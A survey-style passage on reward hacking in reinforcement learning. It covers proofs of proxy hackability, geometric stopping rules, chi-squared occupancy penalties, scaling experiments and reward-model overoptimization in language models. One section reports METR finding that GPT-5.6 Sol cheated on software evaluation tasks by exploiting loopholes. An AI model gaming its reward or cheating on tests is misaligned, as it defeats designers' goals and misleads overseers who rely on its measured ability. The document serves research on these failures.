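The proofs assume a finite number of states and actions, and a reward that depends only on the current state and action. They make no assumption about how the agent learns, which makes the definition very strict. A reward for washing dishes counts as hackable if some policy would leave the dishes dirty and solve climate change, but Skalse and colleagues point out that an agent is very unlikely to come across that policy while learning to wash dishes. Although the theorem shows that nearly every proxy is hackable, they conclude that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking".

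### How a gain turns into a loss

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) explains geometrically why training on a proxy can help at first and then do harm. The paper represents a policy by its occupancy measure, which lists how often the policy takes each action in each state. The policy's return is the sum of these frequencies, each multiplied by the reward for that action in that state. Each policy can therefore be drawn as a point and each reward function as a direction. The points an agent can reach form a solid with flat sides, because no frequency can be negative and the agent's time is limited.

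Suppose a painting agent has 100 strokes. It can spend each one on the background or on the face, or waste it. The proxy gives 1 point for each background stroke and nothing for the others. A viewer values a background stroke at 1 and a face stroke at 1.6. The proxy treats face strokes and wasted strokes as equally worthless, so the steepest route to a higher score takes strokes from both at the same rate:

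| Stage of training | Background | Face | Wasted | Proxy reward | Value to the viewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 10 | 60 | 30 | 10 | 106 |
| No wasted strokes left | 70 | 30 | 0 | 70 | 118 |
| Highest proxy reward | 100 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 |

At first, for every two strokes the agent moves to the background, the viewer gains 2 and loses 1.6, a net gain of 0.4. Once the wasted strokes run out, the agent has reached one of the flat sides, and each further background stroke comes from the face and leaves the viewer 0.6 worse off.

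In this example the two rewards point about 82° apart. If the angle is below 90° and training starts away from the sides, the true reward always rises at first. After training reaches a side, the true reward may keep rising or start to fall. A fall is less likely when the angle is small. It becomes more likely as training continues, because the route turns further from the proxy's direction each time it meets another side.

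Karwowski and colleagues use this to work out when to stop training. The designer chooses θ, the largest plausible angle between the proxy and the true reward. Training stops when the proxy reward gained per unit of distance falls below sin θ times its maximum. In the stroke example, the rate drops to 87% of the maximum once the wasted strokes are gone. If θ is 82°, the threshold is 99%, so training stops at that point, when the painting is worth the most to the viewer. A designer who thought the angle was at most 50° would set the threshold at 77%, and the agent would go on to remove the face.

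The researchers tested the theory in small artificial environments, including grids and randomly connected states, with randomly generated rewards. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments. This figure depends on how they generated the rewards, so it does not estimate how often the same thing happens with proxies that people design. The true reward fell less for short-sighted agents, which suggests that heavy discounting may have partly protected painting agents.

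The stopping rule prevented every fall in true reward, but on average it gave up between 10% and 44% of the reward, depending on the environment. It gave up this much because it guards against every true reward within the chosen angle θ, including those that would have kept rising. If the real angle is larger than θ, the guarantee no longer holds, and training may do as much harm as it would without the rule.

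### Proxies that work under ordinary behaviour

Designers usually choose a proxy because it tracks what they want in the situations they have in mind. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) bases its definition of a proxy on this idea, using a base policy that represents ordinary behaviour (later papers call it the reference policy). A reward is a proxy if its correlation r with the true reward is positive over the states and actions that the base policy visits. The proxy is hackable if a policy that maximises it earns less true reward than the base policy.

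Their main example is a traffic simulation in which a few self-driving cars share the road with human drivers. The true objective is to reduce total commuting time, and the proxy is average speed. When everyone drives normally, higher average speed goes with shorter commuting time. But an agent trained on average speed learns to block the slip road with its own cars, so traffic on the motorway flows freely while the cars on the slip road never arrive. Human drivers hardly ever stop indefinitely on a slip road, so the correlation under ordinary driving did not reflect this behaviour.

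Laidlaw and colleagues prove a lower limit on how much the true reward must improve when an agent moves away from the base policy:

true improvement ≥ (1/r) × [proxy improvement − √((1 − r²) × χ²)].

Both improvements are measured in standard deviations of the corresponding reward under the base policy. The chi-squared divergence, χ², measures how far the new policy's occupancy measure has moved from the base policy's. Each state-action pair has a ratio, which is its frequency under the new policy divided by its frequency under the base policy. χ² is the average of this ratio over the state-action pairs the new policy visits, weighted by how often it visits them, minus 1.

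Suppose the new policy spends all its time on a quarter of what the base policy normally does, and does each of those things four times as often. Then χ² is 3. If r is 0.8, the proxy has to rise by more than 0.6 × √3, or about 1.04 standard deviations, before the formula guarantees any real improvement. If r is 0.5, it has to rise by more than 1.5, so the same rise in a weaker proxy justifies less change in behaviour.

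To apply the result, they train the agent to maximise

J_proxy − λ√χ², with λ = σ√(1 − r²),

where σ is the standard deviation of the proxy reward under the base policy. This differs from the usual KL penalty in two ways. It punishes rare behaviour much more heavily. If a policy always did something that the base policy does once in a million times, its KL divergence would be about 14, but √χ² would be about 1,000. It also compares where the agent ends up as well as what it chooses at each step. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, one policy gave only slightly less insulin at each step than the base policy, yet the patient's glucose drifted far outside the healthy range.

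They compared the penalties in five settings. The table gives the true reward, with higher numbers better, and the traffic and glucose figures are in thousands:

| Setting | Base policy | Proxy alone | KL penalty on actions | χ² penalty on occupancy | Trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
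| Glucose | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | – |
| Watering tomatoes in a small grid | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

Training on the proxy alone did much worse than the base policy in every experiment. The χ² penalty achieved about 85% of the possible improvement in the traffic and glucose tasks, but only 11% in the pandemic simulation, where good policies were presumably very unlike the base policy. For the language model, the two penalties differed by less than the variation between training runs. The comparison also makes every penalty look better than it would in practice, because the researchers report results for whichever penalty strength scored best on the true reward, which a designer could not measure.

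The theorem assumes that the agent does only things the base policy sometimes does, and using it requires an estimate of r. It protects against loss but does not guarantee that any improvement is possible. In painting, recordings of people painting could supply the base policy, and the penalty would then discourage the agent from working in an order that people rarely use.

Later theoretical work has adopted this definition. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes it as less strict than that of Skalse and colleagues, and uses it to prove that the paper's learned rewards are not hackable. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) also builds on it.

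### Sudden losses in more capable agents

Two sets of experiments from 2022 measured how reward hacking changes as systems grow. The systems were tiny by today's standards, so the numbers are mainly of historical interest, but later researchers have confirmed some of the patterns.

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, wrote nine flawed proxies for four simulated tasks: controlling traffic, responding to COVID, treating diabetes and playing the Atari game Riverraid. They then trained agents of different sizes on each proxy. For five of the nine, more capable agents earned less true reward. The result depended on the type of flaw:

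| Flaw | Example | Proxies tested | True reward fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong weights on the right goals | Too small a penalty for changing lanes | 4 | 1 |
| A different measure of the goal | Average speed instead of commuting time | 4 | 3 |
| Too narrow a scope | Speed measured only near the slip road | 1 | 1 |

In four of the five cases the loss was abrupt. When the reward was average speed, small networks let their cars merge onto the motorway, slowing the other traffic slightly. Networks above a certain size learned to stop their cars before the merge, which sharply raised the proxy reward and made the true reward collapse. A designer who had tested only the smaller networks would have had no warning.

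Forms of capability other than size also mattered. In Riverraid, the proxy and true rewards rose together at first, but longer training eventually lowered the true reward. In the traffic task, giving the agent more precise control of its acceleration barely changed the proxy reward but reduced the true reward. In most cases the two rewards had a strong positive correlation even while the agent was hacking the proxy, so a high correlation did not rule out hacking.

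The researchers also chose the "true" rewards in these experiments. In the COVID simulation, the larger network imposed restrictions earlier and kept both hospital use and average restrictions low. Pan and colleagues count this as a failure because restrictions imposed before the public sees signs of infection may be politically damaging. In the diabetes simulation, they trained the agent to reduce health risk and took a poorer patient's total costs as the true objective. Laidlaw and colleagues reversed this in the same simulator, with health as the true objective and the cost of insulin as the proxy.

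Laidlaw and colleagues confirm that unrestricted training on a proxy causes large losses in the traffic, COVID and diabetes simulations. They did not test whether the losses appear suddenly as networks grow, because they compared penalties rather than network sizes. Pan and colleagues tried to detect harmful policies by measuring how much their actions differed from those of a trusted policy, but every detector they report did little better than chance, or worse, on at least one task.

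### Over-optimising a learned reward

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) used a reward model as the proxy. A reward model is a network that scores a language model's answers, usually after learning from people's choices. Collecting enough human judgements would have been too expensive, so a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters took the place of people. The researchers trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to imitate the gold model's choices between pairs of answers. They then optimised a language model against a smaller reward model and checked the results with the gold model.

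They used two methods. One was reinforcement learning. The other, best-of-n sampling, generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. They measured how far each method had moved from the original language model by d, the square root of the KL divergence, and found that these formulas fitted the gold score:

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d).

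The gold score of the original model is set to 0. In both formulas, α determines how quickly the score rises at first, and β how strongly over-optimisation lowers it. Differentiating the formulas shows that the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) for best-of-n, where it is α²/(4β), and at d = e^(α/β − 1) for reinforcement learning, where it is βd.

For example, if α is 1 and β is 0.2, best-of-n sampling reaches its highest gold score, 1.25, at d = 2.5. The KL divergence for best-of-n is log n − (n − 1)/n, so this corresponds to choosing from about 1,400 answers. Choosing from 60,000 would lower the gold score to about 1.16, although the chosen answer's proxy score would be higher. Gao and colleagues proposed their formula after trying up to 1,000 answers, then tested it on up to 60,000 and found that it predicted the results.

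For the gold score to fall, the proxy must make larger or more systematic errors on the unusual answers that optimisation finds. Random errors alone would not be enough. Suppose the proxy score equals the gold score plus independent noise, and the gold score and the noise are normally distributed with equal variance. Answers with proxy scores 2 points above the mean would then have gold scores averaging 1 point above the mean. The proxy would exaggerate the improvement, but answers with higher proxy scores would still be better on average.

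Larger reward models and more training data raised gold scores and reduced over-optimisation. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. The size of the language model mattered less than Pan and colleagues' work might suggest. A 6-billion-parameter model gained less from optimisation than a 1.2-billion-parameter one, but its gold score peaked at almost the same d, and the gap between its proxy and gold scores was about as large. Gao and colleagues compared only two sizes of language model, so this is a weak test of whether capability makes hacking worse. The results may also differ because Pan's larger networks could carry out strategies that the smaller ones did not find, while both of Gao's language models could already write fluent answers.

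*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) extends the result to methods that train a language model directly on people's choices, without a separate reward model. The formula for reinforcement learning also fitted these methods well, with half the error of a quadratic curve, although quality was now measured by how often GPT-4 preferred the model's answers. A correction to stop the models from writing longer answers did not prevent over-optimisation and may have made it worse. Over-optimisation therefore still occurs without a separate reward model, because the training data covers only some of the answers that the model could give.

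The role of the KL penalty is less settled. Gao and colleagues found that it had the same effect on the gold score as stopping training early, but warned that this might depend on their settings. Liu and colleagues' results with image generators suggest that the two effects differ. In a language-model experiment by Laidlaw and colleagues, both penalties kept the true score above its starting point, but the main results do not include a run stopped at its best moment, so they do not compare the penalties with early stopping. Laidlaw and colleagues also found that with enough optimisation a language model could hack even the larger reward model used as the true reward, which means that a gold model is itself a proxy, though a better one.

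### Cheating on tests

Language models can also exploit the tests that measure their abilities. In June 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks to estimate its 50% time horizon. This is how long a person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same basic agent software (METR, 2026).

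The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR treated the cheating. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*, the horizon was about 11.3 hours if METR counted attempts that broke the rules or exploited loopholes as failures, its normal practice, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. R&D World reports that excluding these attempts gave 71 hours, with a margin of error from 13 to 11,400 hours, because it removed the data from several long tasks. METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

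Here the number of passed tests is the proxy, and the ability to do the work is the true objective. METR could correct only for the cheating it detected, so any undetected cases would make even the 11.3-hour figure too high. The figures come from an evaluation, so they do not show whether the model learned to cheat from its training rewards. OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve METR's post before publication.

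### Wrong rewards and silent rewards

A misspecified reward can give a higher score to the outcome people like less, or give two outcomes the same score when people care about the difference. L2 distance makes the first error on the striped row of pixels, where it ranks plain grey above the right stripes slightly out of place. An undiscounted image-matching reward makes the second error with brush strokes, because it gives the same score to every order that produces the same final image.

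Amodei and colleagues similarly distinguish reward hacking from negative side effects. An agent hacks its reward when it finds an easy solution that defeats the designer's purpose. Side effects arise because an objective that covers only one task implicitly gives no weight to anything else. If a robot earns reward only for moving a box across a room, it will probably knock over a vase in its way, even if the reward correctly specifies where the box should go.

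A designer can test whether a reward omits a feature that people care about or scores it wrongly by changing only that feature. If the score does not change, the reward omits the feature, and if the score rises when people think the result is worse, the reward is wrong. Further training on a wrong reward pushes the agent towards the reward's mistakes. When the reward omits a feature, other factors shape the result, such as the agent's starting point, which largely determined the stroke order of Nakano's digit-drawing agents.

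However, a reward that omits one thing can easily rank combinations of things wrongly. Skalse and colleagues describe a robot that should clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, all equally important. If the reward leaves out only the kitchen, it is unhackable as long as the robot picks a fixed set of rooms. If it leaves out the bedroom as well, the robot earns more for cleaning the attic alone than for cleaning the other two rooms. Roughly, an omission is safe when everything left out matters no more in total than any single thing the reward includes.

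Leaving something out of a reward does the most harm when it competes with something the reward counts. In the example of the 100 strokes, the proxy did not account for the face, and the agent removed it because the background needed the strokes. Skalse and colleagues cite a 2020 result by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, who proved that if a proxy covers only some of the things that matter, maximising it can make the true reward arbitrarily low. The proof assumes that each further improvement in one thing adds less value and requires giving up more of the others. Even a slight conflict can be enough, since an agent that maximises the proxy will not give up any reward, however small, to protect something that earns none.

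The COVID simulation provides some experimental evidence about misspecified rewards. The proxy reward omitted political cost, and it scored the larger network's early restrictions higher than a response that was better overall by the researchers' standard.

Fixing a reward that ranks outcomes wrongly means changing the ranking, for example with a better image metric. A reward that omits something important needs an additional term or a limit on what the agent can do, but the designer may not think of everything that matters. Amodei and colleagues point out that a room contains many things an agent could damage, from electrical sockets to the paint on the walls. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) argues that to avoid side effects, an agent has to understand the value of everything around it relative to its task. It also mentions inverse reward design, a method that treats the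 designer's reward as incomplete and has avoided some side effects.

A more general approach is to penalise the agent for changing its surroundings. Amodei and colleagues point out that the simplest version, which penalises any difference from the starting state, would lead the agent to try to prevent changes unrelated to it, including those other people make. The penalty could instead compare the result with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing, but doing nothing can cause harm, for instance when a robot is already carrying a heavy box. In either version, the designer again has to choose a distance between states. Pixel distance would count a spinning fan as constant change but barely register a crack in a vase.
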